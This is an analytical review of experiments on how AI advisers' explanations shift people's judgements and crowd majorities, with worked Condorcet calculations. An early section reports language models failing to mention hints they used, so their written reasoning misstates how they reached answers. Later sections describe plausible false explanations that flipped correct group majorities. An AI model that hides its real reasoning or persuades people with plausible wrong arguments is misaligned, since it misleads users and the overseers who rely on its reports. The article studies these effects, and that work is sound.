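# How AI explanations change group judgements, and what this means for persuasion and manipulation

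## What is an AI explanation, and how is its effect on a judgement measured?

An AI adviser is a system that gives a verdict on a question that a person or group then decides. Doctors use such systems to screen for breast cancer, lenders to assess loans, and ordinary people to check whether a claim is true by asking a chatbot. Sometimes the adviser gives only a verdict. Often it now adds an explanation, partly because the language models behind chatbots write fluent reasons on request, and partly because designers hope that reasons will help people catch the system's mistakes, though only experiments can show whether they do. The answer matters more when many people consult the same adviser and then vote, because reasons that sway a few voters can change the result of a close vote.

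### Verdicts, confidence and reasons

An adviser can add a level of confidence and reasons to a verdict, and an experimenter can vary the two separately. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019), people saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which held more. A recorded voice then said either "I think it was on the left" or "I'm sure it was on the left", without giving a reason. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that confident advisers sway people more, in some settings whether or not their confidence matches their accuracy. This complicates the study of explanations, because fluent reasons tend to sound confident, and an experimenter who adds them to a verdict may be adding confidence too.

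Explanations also differ in form. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, and their system highlighted the words that most influenced its verdict. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used explanations written in sentences. A small statistical model predicted, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. A standard technique then identified the three facts that had contributed most to the prediction, and a separate language model turned them into prose.

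With a chatbot, the same model produces the verdict and the reasons for it, but the reasons may not describe how the model reached the verdict. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the computations inside one of the company's models as it added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A reader who checks that arithmetic will be rightly convinced that the sum is 95, even though the model used a different method.

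Researchers call an explanation faithful when it identifies the factors that mattered in producing an answer and correctly describes how they led to it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collect evidence that the step-by-step reasoning language models write out often fails this standard. In one kind of test, experimenters add a suggested answer to the question and check whether a model that adopts the suggestion mentions it. Two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned it about 25% and 39% of the time. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate the problem, since using the suggestion doesn't necessarily make the rest of a model's reasoning false.

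Later studies support this, and also found that models acknowledge the hint much less often in their final answers than in their working. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared twelve reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Words acknowledging the hint appeared in 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the answers meant for users. For one of these models, GPT-OSS-120B, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 93.0% and zero. The twelve-model comparison relies on keyword matching, so its figures are approximate, but the 59-point gap is large enough to remain even if many matches were wrong.

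An "explanation" is any text or display that an adviser offers as the reasons for a verdict, whether or not it is faithful to how the adviser reached that verdict. Faithfulness matters a great deal to an engineer who wants to predict the system's next mistake, but a group trying to settle a question about the world more immediately needs reasons that are true and relevant.

### The judge-then-advice experiment

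Researchers usually measure the effect of advice with the judge-advisor system, a method from studies of human advisers. A person (the judge) answers a question, sees the advice, and answers again. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their own first estimate and another student's, and gave a final estimate. More accurate final estimates earned a small bonus, which gave the students a reason to use good advice.

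For numerical answers the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If someone first estimates 40, hears an adviser say 80 and settles on 50, they have moved 10 of the 40 units between the two opinions, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice, 0.5 if they settle halfway and 1 if they adopt it fully. It is undefined when the two opinions are the same, and hard to interpret when the final answer falls outside the range between them, which happened in fewer than 5% of Yaniv's cases.

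People answering a yes-or-no question can't move partway towards an adviser's answer, so researchers count how often they switch to it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of answers people changed to match the adviser's, divided by the number of cases in which they first disagreed with the adviser.

Both measures need the first answer, because without it researchers can't tell someone the advice persuaded from someone who already agreed with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this two-step design. The design is less realistic because many people ask a chatbot before forming a view, and someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it harder than they otherwise would.

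### Reliance, discernment and two kinds of success

Reliance is how often people adopt the adviser's verdict. Trust is a feeling, and people can rely on an adviser they don't trust. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option. Overreliance means adopting a verdict that is wrong. Discernment is the difference between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice. An explanation that makes people ten percentage points more likely to follow both kinds raises reliance by ten points but doesn't change discernment.

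Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that look only at cases where person and adviser begin by disagreeing. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that correct advice repairs. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that survive wrong advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give 200 answers to yes-or-no questions and that the adviser is right half the time:

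| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 |

People received correct advice on 40 answers they had first got wrong, and they corrected 24 of them, so relative AI reliance is 60%. They received wrong advice on 60 answers they had first got right, and they kept 45 of them, so relative self-reliance is 75%. Overall, the number of right answers rose from 120 to 129. Neither percentage means much alone, because a person who always followed the advice would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, and a person who never followed it would score the reverse.

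Discernment is harder to measure from the same table. People ended up agreeing with 84 of the 100 correct verdicts and 55 of the 100 incorrect ones, a difference of 29 points. But they already knew something about the questions, so they would have agreed with 60 correct verdicts and 40 incorrect ones even if they had ignored the adviser, which accounts for 20 of the 29 points.

Measures of overreliance can mislead in a similar way. Counting every case where the person's final answer matches the AI's wrong verdict gives 55%, but in 40 of those 55 cases the person already held the wrong answer. Counting only the right answers that people abandoned gives 15 out of 60, or 25%. Raees and Papangelis found both conventions in use, so two papers can report very different overreliance for identical behaviour. The narrower convention also misses cases where an adviser confirms somebody's mistake and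 leaves them surer of it.

In the hotel-review experiment, about 200 people each judged sixteen reviews, with advice that was correct for half of them. Highlighting the influential words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference right at the conventional threshold of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting did more than make people follow the system more often, which is a fair reading, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest loss of self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several styles and found a clear trade-off: explanations that included examples did better on repairs than word-or-feature explanations, but worse on survivals than no explanation.

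### What psychologists already knew about advice

People give advice too little weight. The article *Seeking advice* calls this the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgements. The name for it, egocentric discounting, goes back to Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). In Yaniv's study of historical dates, the mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5, the weight that would average the two estimates. On his sample question, a student who dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and saw another's guess of 1830 would, at the mean weight, have moved to about 1885. Averaging the guesses would have given 1867 or 1868, much closer to the correct date of 1869. Averaging is not always this accurate, but it is usually more accurate than the revisions people make.

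According to Yaniv, people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's, so their own opinion looks better supported. Consistent with this, students who knew more about a question gave the advice less weight. Advice far from a person's first estimate also moved them proportionally less than advice close to it. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends discounting as a habit suited to life outside the laboratory, where trusting too readily can end very badly, even though participants would earn more in the laboratory if they listened more.

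If Yaniv is right about the cause, an explanation should raise the weight of advice, because it gives people the adviser's reasons to compare with their own. The reasons do not need to be true to have this effect.

People who discount advice can still be influenced by it. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier studies in which numerical estimates moved almost 50% of the way towards advice that people considered perfect, about 30% towards average advice, and about 10% towards advice they considered bad. It also reports that people discount advice from algorithms less than advice from other individuals. The percentages are averages over many people, and one study in the summary suggests that individuals mostly either keep their answer or switch to the adviser's. This matters for a vote, because a close majority can be overturned if one person in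 ten switches, whereas perhaps no vote changes if everybody moves a tenth of the way.

### Right and wrong verdicts, good and bad reasons

The quality of an explanation and the correctness of the verdict vary separately. Raees and Papangelis describe work on bird identification in which a correct label could come with an incorrect explanation, and the reverse. Take the claim that the Suez Canal opened before the Panama Canal, which is true (1869 against 1914). An adviser might offer any of the following:

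| Explanation | With the right verdict ("true") | With the wrong verdict ("false") |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "Suez opened in 1869 and Panama in 1914." | "Panama already had a coast-to-coast transport route in 1855." |
| Visibly poor | "Canals are important, and cats dislike water." | "Canals are important, and cats dislike water." |
| False but plausible | "Suez opened in 1830, long before Panama." | "A French company finished the Panama Canal in 1858." |

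An explanation is visibly poor if an attentive reader can tell, without outside knowledge, that it is irrelevant or vague, or that it contradicts its own verdict. Seeing such a fault could alert readers to a wrong verdict, but it could also put them off a correct one.

In the right-hand column, the first statement is true but misleading, because the 1855 route was a railway, and the claim about the French company is false. A reader who knows nothing about Panama cannot tell which is which. The term plausible wrong explanation therefore covers any coherent, relevant-sounding explanation that supports a false verdict, whatever its origin. Honest systems often produce them. Tsuchiya and Baba set their advisers to be right on 35 of 50 cases, and in the other 15 the explanations still drew on the facts that had driven the prediction. If someone produces a plausible wrong explanation on purpose,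 it is a deceptive explanation and raises questions of manipulation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), drawing on earlier experiments, says that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic.

### Crowds and discussing groups

All these measures describe one person at one screen. Groups can reach a judgement in two ways. In a crowd, people judge separately and somebody averages or counts their answers. In a discussing group, such as a jury or a committee, people talk before they decide. A researcher can form a crowd from a judge-then-advice experiment afterwards, by counting the final answers and seeing which side has more, but can't recreate a discussion from the same data.

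Crowds are accurate because their members judge independently. Tsuchiya and Baba explain that the random errors in separate opinions tend to offset one another, which brings the average closer to the truth. When a thousand people have read the same plausible but wrong explanation, their errors are correlated because they share a source, and adding more readers of the same text does not cancel them.

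Discussion can improve or worsen a group's judgement. Pescetelli and Yeung describe an experiment on visual judgements in which people who could talk to each other outperformed the best individual among them, while people who got feedback on accuracy but could not talk gained no such benefit. Tsuchiya and Baba report that in the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic study, participants went along with a unanimous and plainly wrong set of peers on 37% of trials. Some people conform because they think the others are better informed, and some to avoid the awkwardness of standing apart. Discussion may also change how an AI explanation reaches people. A member who found it convincing can put it in her own words, and the rest of the group then hears the argument from a colleague, perhaps without learning where it came from.

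## Can a plausible wrong explanation turn a correct majority into an incorrect one?

A 2023 experiment by Sergeeva and colleagues suggests that it can. Three groups of about a hundred Americans rated the same health claims before and after reading advice from what they believed was an AI fact-checker. The advice was wrong about three claims that each group had, overall, judged correctly at first. The group that read plausible reasons for the wrong verdicts changed its overall judgement to the incorrect one on all three claims, while the group that read only the verdicts remained correct. The plausible reasons were written by ChatGPT 3.5, a much weaker model than current ones.

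### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and told them they were testing an AI assistant for checking health misinformation. The assistant was a simulation with prepared answers. Participants rated ten statements, shown in random order, from -10 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct). After rating each one, they read the assistant's advice and could change their rating. The assistant was right about five statements and wrong about five. At the end, the researchers told everyone the study's real purpose and the correct answers.

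The statements came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions for testing whether language models give true answers or merely plausible ones. The assistant wrongly endorsed the statement "If you drink too much alcohol, you can take a shower to sober up", as well as the claims that coughing can stop a heart attack, that food causes type 1 diabetes, and that the menstrual cycles of women who live together synchronise. Its fifth error was calling a true statement false: "Washing packaged chicken before cooking increases your risk of food poisoning".

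The researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive one kind of advice throughout. The first group read a fixed sentence with no reasons, "Based on the data collected by the system, it is likely to be TRUE" (or "FALSE"). The second group read a verdict with an explanation chosen for its low quality, which was off-topic, deliberately vague, or in favour of a different conclusion. The third group read a plausible explanation. The researchers had ChatGPT argue both for and against each statement, then showed only the arguments that matched the verdict. They meant this to imitate a capable model that honestly repeats popular errors, but the wrong explanations were deceptive because the researchers requested arguments for the false side and withheld the arguments against it.

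For the claim about the shower, the plausible explanation was that alcohol dehydrates people, a shower helps hydrate the skin, and drinking water in the shower hydrates the rest of the body. The argument is weak because it never connects hydration with being sober, but every sentence sounds sensible and stays on the subject. The low-quality explanation recommended soda. For the claim about menstrual cycles, the plausible explanation described a study of women in a college dormitory by the psychologist Martha McClintock, who proposed the idea in the 1970s. Nothing in that description is invented, and a reader would need to know how the idea had fared since then to see the problem.

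### How far individual people moved

For each wrong verdict, the table shows the percentage of people who moved at all towards the advice and the percentage who changed sides. The second figure includes people who started with no opinion and then formed one.

| Claim with a wrong verdict | Bare verdict: moved / changed sides | Poor explanation: moved / changed sides | Plausible explanation: moved / changed sides |
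|---|---|---|---|
| A shower sobers you up | 53% / 28% | 41% / 18% | 73% / 36% |
| Coughing stops a heart attack | 66% / 31% | 79% / 43% | 89% / 57% |
| Food causes type 1 diabetes | 58% / 35% | 69% / 33% | 81% / 49% |
| Washing chicken raises the risk of food poisoning | 43% / 23% | 47% / 16% | 53% / 25% |
| Menstrual cycles synchronise | 54% / 12% | 58% / 16% | 64% / 18% |

Averaged over the five claims the assistant got wrong, 26% of people changed sides after a bare verdict, 25% after a poor explanation and 37% after a plausible one. Plausible explanations had almost the same effect on the five statements where the assistant was right, raising the share who changed sides from 23% to 34%. On the looser measure of any movement, they added 17 points for wrong verdicts and 5.5 for right ones, but the two sets contain different statements, and five in each is too few to conclude much from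 the difference.

Sergeeva and colleagues then ran two regressions, using the bare-verdict group as the baseline. The first estimated the odds that a person moved towards the advice. Plausible explanations raised those odds on five of the ten statements, roughly doubling them for the shower and tripling them for diabetes. Poor explanations raised them on one. The second estimated how far people moved. Averaged over all ten statements, people given a bare verdict moved 2.7 points towards the advice. A poor explanation added less than a tenth of a point, and a plausible one added 2.0 points.

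On the three claims that matter most here, plausible explanations moved people about twice as far as bare verdicts did. The shift rose from 2.7 to 5.5 points on the shower, from 3.2 to 7.2 on coughing and from 3.7 to 7.3 on diabetes. The researchers conclude that getting any advice matters more than the quality of the reasons, and that the first effect often "dwarfs" the second. That is plainly right for poor explanations but too strong for plausible ones, particularly on these three claims.

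The study also had no group that rated the statements twice without getting advice in between, so nobody knows how much ratings would have drifted anyway, or how much participants changed them because they thought a test of an assistant called for it. This weakens the claim about advice in general but not the comparison between kinds of explanation, since all three groups went through the same procedure. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* describes an experiment that did include a group without advice, in which 370 students judged résumés. Those without advice scored 68%, while performance with incorrect advice, some from an AI and some from a human, was 58%. In a second experiment, the figures were 68% and 56%. Incorrect advice does seem to make people's judgements worse than they would have been without it.

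Few participants noticed problems with the plausible explanations. When the researchers asked how to improve the assistant, 29% of the people who had read poor explanations complained that the answers did not match the questions. In the group that had read five plausible arguments for false conclusions, one person found one explanation slightly off.

### Trust predicted little

Participants also rated how much they trusted the assistant's information. The correlation between trust and opinion change was weak to moderate on most statements. On a scale where 0 means that trust didn't predict the shifts at all and 1 that it predicted them perfectly, the average over the ten statements was about 0.30 in the bare-verdict group, 0.27 in the poor-explanation group and 0.16 in the plausible group.

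Sergeeva and colleagues call this pattern the "blind faith" effect. On their account, people who get no reasons, or useless ones, can rely only on the system's reputation. People who get a plausible argument judge the argument itself, and can think it makes sense even if they distrust the assistant. That fits Yaniv's idea that people discount advice because they can't see the adviser's reasons. But the researchers measured trust only once, after all ten statements, so they couldn't tell how it varied between statements, and the advice itself may have affected people's trust. Still, the weak correlation suggests that being sceptical of the assistant may not protect users from a bad argument.

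The researchers also found no type of person who was easy to mislead. Age, gender, education and self-reported expertise did not predict who changed their mind, and a statistical model using all of them did no better than guessing that everybody moves towards the AI. But only ten of the 300 participants rated their medical expertise at four or five out of five, so the experiment can't show how a crowd of doctors would have done.

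### From individual shifts to the crowd's answer

To see what the shifts did to each group as a whole, the researchers recorded which side it was on before and after the wrong advice:

| Claim with a wrong verdict | Before advice, all groups | After a bare verdict | After a poor explanation | After a plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shower sobers you up | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
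| Coughing stops a heart attack | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Food causes type 1 diabetes | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Washing chicken raises the risk of food poisoning | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Menstrual cycles synchronise | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The last two claims can't show a reversal because the groups already leaned toward the wrong answer. On the other three, a verdict without an explanation reversed no majorities, poor explanations reversed one, and plausible explanations reversed all three. The paper gives no such table for the five statements with correct advice, so it is unclear how often plausible explanations corrected a majority that started out wrong.

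On both claims, people started out leaning clearly toward the correct answer. The table doesn't show how far they leaned, but the average shifts put limits on it, if the table records average ratings and the three groups started from about the same place. On the shower claim, a bare verdict moved the average up by 2.7 points, which did not take it past zero, while a plausible explanation moved it up by 5.5 points, which did. The starting average must therefore have been between -2.7 and -5.5. The same reasoning puts the starting average for the coughing claim between -4.5 and -7.2, a fairly firm rejection. Readers of the plausible explanation abandoned that rejection after one paragraph about "cough CPR", even though the paragraph described the technique as suitable only for trained people without access to a defibrillator.

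The explanation that reversed a majority despite being labelled poor was really a plausible wrong one. It reported that a new study, presented at a meeting of the American Diabetes Association, had linked one or two sugary drinks a day to type 1 diabetes in children, and an attentive reader could not see anything wrong with that without outside knowledge. Sergeeva and colleagues also labelled as poor a similar text about "recent research" on coughing, which moved more people than the verdict alone did. The explanation about soda, which was visibly irrelevant, moved fewer people than the verdict alone. The finding that poor explanations work about as well as none comes from averaging these cases, so it may hide two opposite effects.

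The diabetes reversal was also very narrow. Only one group's average crossed zero, but the two groups shifted by similar amounts. The average shift was 4.7 points with the low-quality text and 3.7 with the verdict alone, a difference well within chance. Slightly fewer people changed sides with the text (33%) than with the verdict alone (35%).

### How much weight three reversals can bear

The researchers write in their discussion that "relatively simple, non-detailed advice was able to flip the public consensus", and that contrary advice did so in every case where the majority had been right. Their table contradicts this, showing four reversals out of a possible nine (three groups and three claims). The simplest advice, a bare verdict, produced no reversals, and only the plausible explanations changed the majority answer every time.

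It is also unclear what "majority" means. The table's caption describes averaged ratings, whereas the text refers to majority opinion, and the two can differ. Suppose six people rate a claim -3 and four rate it 8. The average is 1.4, which counts as "correct", although most of the group thinks the claim is incorrect. If a few people moved from one end of the scale to the other, they could reverse the average without changing the result of a vote.

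Plausible explanations almost certainly reversed two majorities, in the ordinary sense of more than half the group, and may well have reversed a third. After the plausible explanation of coughing, 57% of the group changed sides. If they all moved towards the advice, as seems likely, more than half the group ended up wrong. For diabetes the figure is 49%, or 48 people if the group had 97 members, as its percentages imply. One more person who had believed the claim from the start would complete the wrong majority. The shower is less certain, because 35 people changed sides and a wrong majority would need another 14 who already believed that a shower sobers you up.

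Three claims are still very few. If chance alone had distributed three reversals among the six results for bare verdicts and plausible explanations, all three would have occurred with plausible explanations one time in twenty. The evidence that plausible text moved these people further on these three claims is much firmer, because it rests on about a hundred ratings per group. The experiment can't establish how often the same thing would happen with other claims. All the statements concerned health, most participants reported no medical expertise, and few people have a political or personal stake in whether coughing stops a heart attack.

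The paper is a manuscript marked as submitted to the Association for Computing Machinery, and it contains some drafting errors. In the first regression, the row for coughing gives the same interval (0.019 to 1.388) and the same p-value for poor and plausible explanations. The estimate for plausible explanations, 1.805, lies outside that interval, so someone probably copied the numbers from the entry for poor explanations. The mistake doesn't affect the crowd result, and the underlying difference (66% of people moved by a bare verdict, 89% by a plausible explanation) is far too large to attribute to chance in groups of this size.

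Participants also had little reason to be accurate. The researchers acknowledge that people might take more care if mistakes could harm them, as a wrong decision about a heart attack can. Some newer evidence suggests that modest payments would not have changed much. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, researchers at French and Italian universities found that access to AI advice cut accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised confidence from 30% to 76%, and that paying people made little difference. But a small payment isn't the same as a risk to one's health, and a patient with time can look for a second source, while the people in the 2023 experiment had only the assistant.

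### What later studies add

Later experiments confirm that wrong advice sways many people, though the share varies greatly with the task. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) pooled ten datasets and found that people rejected 80% of the wrong advice that contradicted their first answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched to the AI's wrong answer 32% of the time if they had used AI before and 40% if they had not. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 78% of people agreed with wrong answers from a language model that gave neither reasons nor sources. But the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot study, so there was no correct majority to overturn.

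The evidence that reasons make wrong advice more powerful is less clear than the 2023 result suggests. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested the same advice with and without written explanations. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The results may differ because most people in the 2026 study followed the wrong advice even without an explanation, leaving fewer to persuade. Another possible reason is that Sergeeva and colleagues used text written to argue for a fixed conclusion, which may persuade better than an ordinary explanation of a system's output.

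Readers seem to have trouble noticing bad answers, at least on health questions. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants imagined themselves as patients and rated how likely they were to follow various answers. The average rating was 3.68 for doctors' answers and 3.85 for low-accuracy AI answers, but the difference was not significant.

Very few studies measure majority judgements, and those that do are more reassuring about advice in general. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) examined 29 participants who marked cells with an AI's help. Usually no more than half of them agreed when the AI flagged a cell by mistake, so a majority vote would have rejected most of its false alarms. But these participants could check the cell themselves, while a layperson who reads that coughing keeps blood moving has nothing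 to check the claim against.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) measured majority votes on cancer diagnoses. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and the majority 70.5%. With AI help during the task, individuals reached 75.5% and the majority 82.6%, and people shared fewer of their remaining mistakes. A generally accurate adviser can therefore make a group more accurate and its errors more varied. But these totals combine cases where the advice was good with cases where it was bad, so some correct majorities may have become incorrect even though overall accuracy rose.

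Reading the same text can also lead people to the same mistake even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read an AI system's written reasoning and answered 50 questions about how it had reached its conclusions. They were asked to interpret the reasoning, not to take advice from it. On half the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time.

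None of these studies repeats the central comparison, in which people whose majority is initially right get wrong advice, with or without reasons, and researchers then check whether the majority is still right. *Show me the evidence* (2026) comes close. Its 208 participants checked factual claims with an AI whose verdicts were sometimes wrong. About a third saw an explanation of the verdict, a third saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Counting the final answers to each claim would show whether the majority was wrong among participants who saw reasons for the verdict but right among those who didn't.

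## How can advice improve individuals and still make the majority worse?

An adviser that is right more often than the people who consult it will usually make them more accurate, but it can also make their majority vote less accurate. When people judge independently, the majority may be right far more often than any one of them. Shared advice can reduce that advantage, because wrong advice misleads many voters on the same question. An explanation that makes the advice more persuasive can therefore help individuals while harming the majority.

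### Condorcet's jury theorem

The answer builds on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) use its modern form in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. This form concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half. The votes are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong gives no information about whether another is. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) call such results the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy, which defend majority rule by arguing that it tends to find the right answer.

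For an odd number of voters N, the probability is

P(majority right) = Σ C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of N. Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 voters the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

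The voters in the larger group know no more than those in the smaller one. On a typical question, about 40 of the 101 are wrong, but the majority is wrong only if at least 51 are, which is rare when voters err independently. By the same theorem, if each of the 101 is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

The philosopher Estlund argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that common influences, such as shared advice, do not easily rule in or rule out the independence the theorem requires. Whether votes are independent depends on what one holds fixed. Suppose everybody has read the same wrong explanation and each person decides alone whether to believe it. Their votes on that question can still be independent, but each person's chance of being right has fallen, perhaps below one half. Over many questions, with advice that is sometimes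 right and sometimes wrong, the same people's votes are correlated, because one voter's mistake suggests that the advice was bad and that others probably made the same mistake. Both descriptions give the same result when used to calculate how often the majority is right across those questions.

### How many people must wrong advice convert?

Suppose a share c of a large crowd is right at first, and wrong advice then converts a share s of those people. The share still right is c × (1 − s). The majority reverses when this falls below one half, which happens when

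s > 1 − 1/(2c)

| Share of the crowd right at first (c) | Share of them that wrong advice must convert (s) |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 17% |
| 70% | about 29% |
| 80% | 37.5% |

If 60% of a crowd is right, the crowd will be split 50-50 once one in six of its correct members switches to the wrong answer. Mathematicians worked out the same threshold in the 1980s for crowds in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some fixed probability. An AI adviser that everybody consults has the same role in the calculation as the opinion leader.

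Experiments already provide the data to calculate s. It is 100% minus relative self-reliance, defined earlier as the share of initially right answers that survive wrong advice. In the pooled data of *Beyond AI advice*, people rejected 80% of the wrong advice that contradicted them, so s was 20%. At that rate, wrong advice would overturn a correct majority of up to 62.5%. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, s was 28.1% when the system gave only its verdict and 30.5% when it also highlighted the influential words. At those rates, wrong advice would overturn correct majorities of up to about 70% and 72%, respectively.

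Highlighting words therefore made little difference to which majorities were at risk. The plausible explanations in the 2023 health experiment seem to have mattered much more, since they reversed three correct group judgements that verdicts alone did not change. All these rates are averages over many people and questions, but the result of a vote depends on how persuasive the advice is on that particular question.

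### An illustrative vote with 101 people

The following numbers are invented. A group of 101 people votes on a long series of yes-or-no questions, and each person is right 60% of the time. They all consult the same adviser, which is right 80% of the time. Whether the advice is right or wrong, it changes the minds of 10% of the people who disagree with it when given without an explanation, and 30% when given with one.

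When bare advice is right, a tenth of the 40% who were wrong switch to the right answer, which raises each person's chance of being right from 60% to 64%. When it is wrong, a tenth of the 60% who were right switch to the wrong answer, which lowers that chance from 60% to 54%. The advice is right on four questions out of five, so each person's average chance is 0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 54% = 62%.

Explained advice has the same effects, but three times as large. Each person's chance of being right rises to 72% when the advice is right and falls to 42% when it is wrong, so the average is 0.8 × 72% + 0.2 × 42% = 66%. Anyone who measured only individuals would conclude that advice helps and explained advice helps more.

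The majority's accuracy comes from putting these chances into Condorcet's formula, separately for right and wrong advice, and then combining the results in the same proportions:

| | No advice | Bare advice | Explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy when the advice is right | 60% | 64% | 72% |
| Individual accuracy when the advice is wrong | 60% | 54% | 42% |
| **Individual accuracy overall** | **60%** | **62%** | **66%** |
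| Majority accuracy when the advice is right | 98% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| Majority accuracy when the advice is wrong | 98% | 79% | 5% |
| **Majority accuracy overall** | **98%** | **96%** | **81%** |

Good advice barely improves the majority's result, because the correct side would have won anyway. When explained advice is right, about 12 more people vote correctly, but the correct side already had about 61 votes and needed only 51. When the advice is wrong, about 18 people leave the correct side, which drops to about 42 votes and loses. The average individual score counts every vote gained or lost equally, but the majority result changes only when enough people switch to move the correct side above or below half.

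Whether explained advice helps the majority depends on the size of the group, even with the same people and the same adviser. A committee of 11 is right 75% of the time without advice, 79% with bare advice and 81% with explained advice. With so few voters, the majority can easily be wrong by chance, and the adviser prevents more of these errors than it adds. Explained advice starts to make the majority less accurate at a little over twenty voters. With 1,001 voters, the majority is almost always right without advice and right 99.9% of the time with bare advice, but only 80% of the time with explained advice, the same as the adviser alone.

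Explanations do more harm in this example than some experiments would suggest. In the example, they triple the conversion rate, raising it from below the 17% threshold to above it. With the conversion rates from the hotel-review experiment instead, a crowd that began 60% right would have a correct majority about 82% of the time after bare advice and 81% after explained advice, so almost all the damage would come from the advice itself. An explanation changes the result for a large crowd only when it moves the conversion rate across the threshold.

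### When shared advice helps a majority

The loss in the worked example follows from several assumptions. The voters are independent and equally accurate before they see the advice, everyone sees the same advice, and nobody discusses it. The adviser is as likely to be wrong on easy questions as on hard ones, and it is equally persuasive whether it is right or wrong.

Relaxing the last assumption only partly solves the problem. Suppose explanations convert 30% of the people who disagree when the advice is right, but only 15% when it is wrong. Individual accuracy rises to 68%, higher than in any column of the table. The majority is right about 92% of the time, well above 81% but still less often than with bare advice or no advice, because explanations of wrong advice still reduce a 60% majority to 51%.

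Advice can still help the majority if the adviser is accurate enough. In the example, the adviser must be right more than about 91% of the time if it gives advice alone, and more than about 98% of the time if it also explains the advice. The second figure is the majority's own accuracy without help. Once advice is persuasive enough to decide the vote, it improves the result only if the adviser is more accurate than the whole group, not just its average member.

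Advice can easily improve the majority's accuracy when individual voters are not very accurate. If each of 101 voters is right only 52% of the time on their own, their majority is right about 66% of the time without advice and 80% with explained advice.

A majority can also be wrong because group members share a mistake before any adviser is involved. On a question where a popular misconception leaves each voter only 40% likely to be right, the unaided majority is right about 2% of the time. Bare advice raises this to 17% and explained advice to 76%, because persuasive advice can overturn incorrect majorities as well as correct ones. If nearly one in five questions were of this kind and the rest were as before, the gains and losses from explained advice would cancel out over the series.

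Real groups may often be closer to this mixture than to Condorcet's ideal. In the cancer diagnoses in *Tool and Trainer?*, individuals without AI were right 67.8% of the time and the majority only 70.5%. A majority of three independent voters with that individual accuracy would be right about 76% of the time, so the participants must have been making many of the same mistakes. Advice could therefore remove little of the benefit of voting but correct many shared mistakes, which fits the large gain that AI help brought to the majority.

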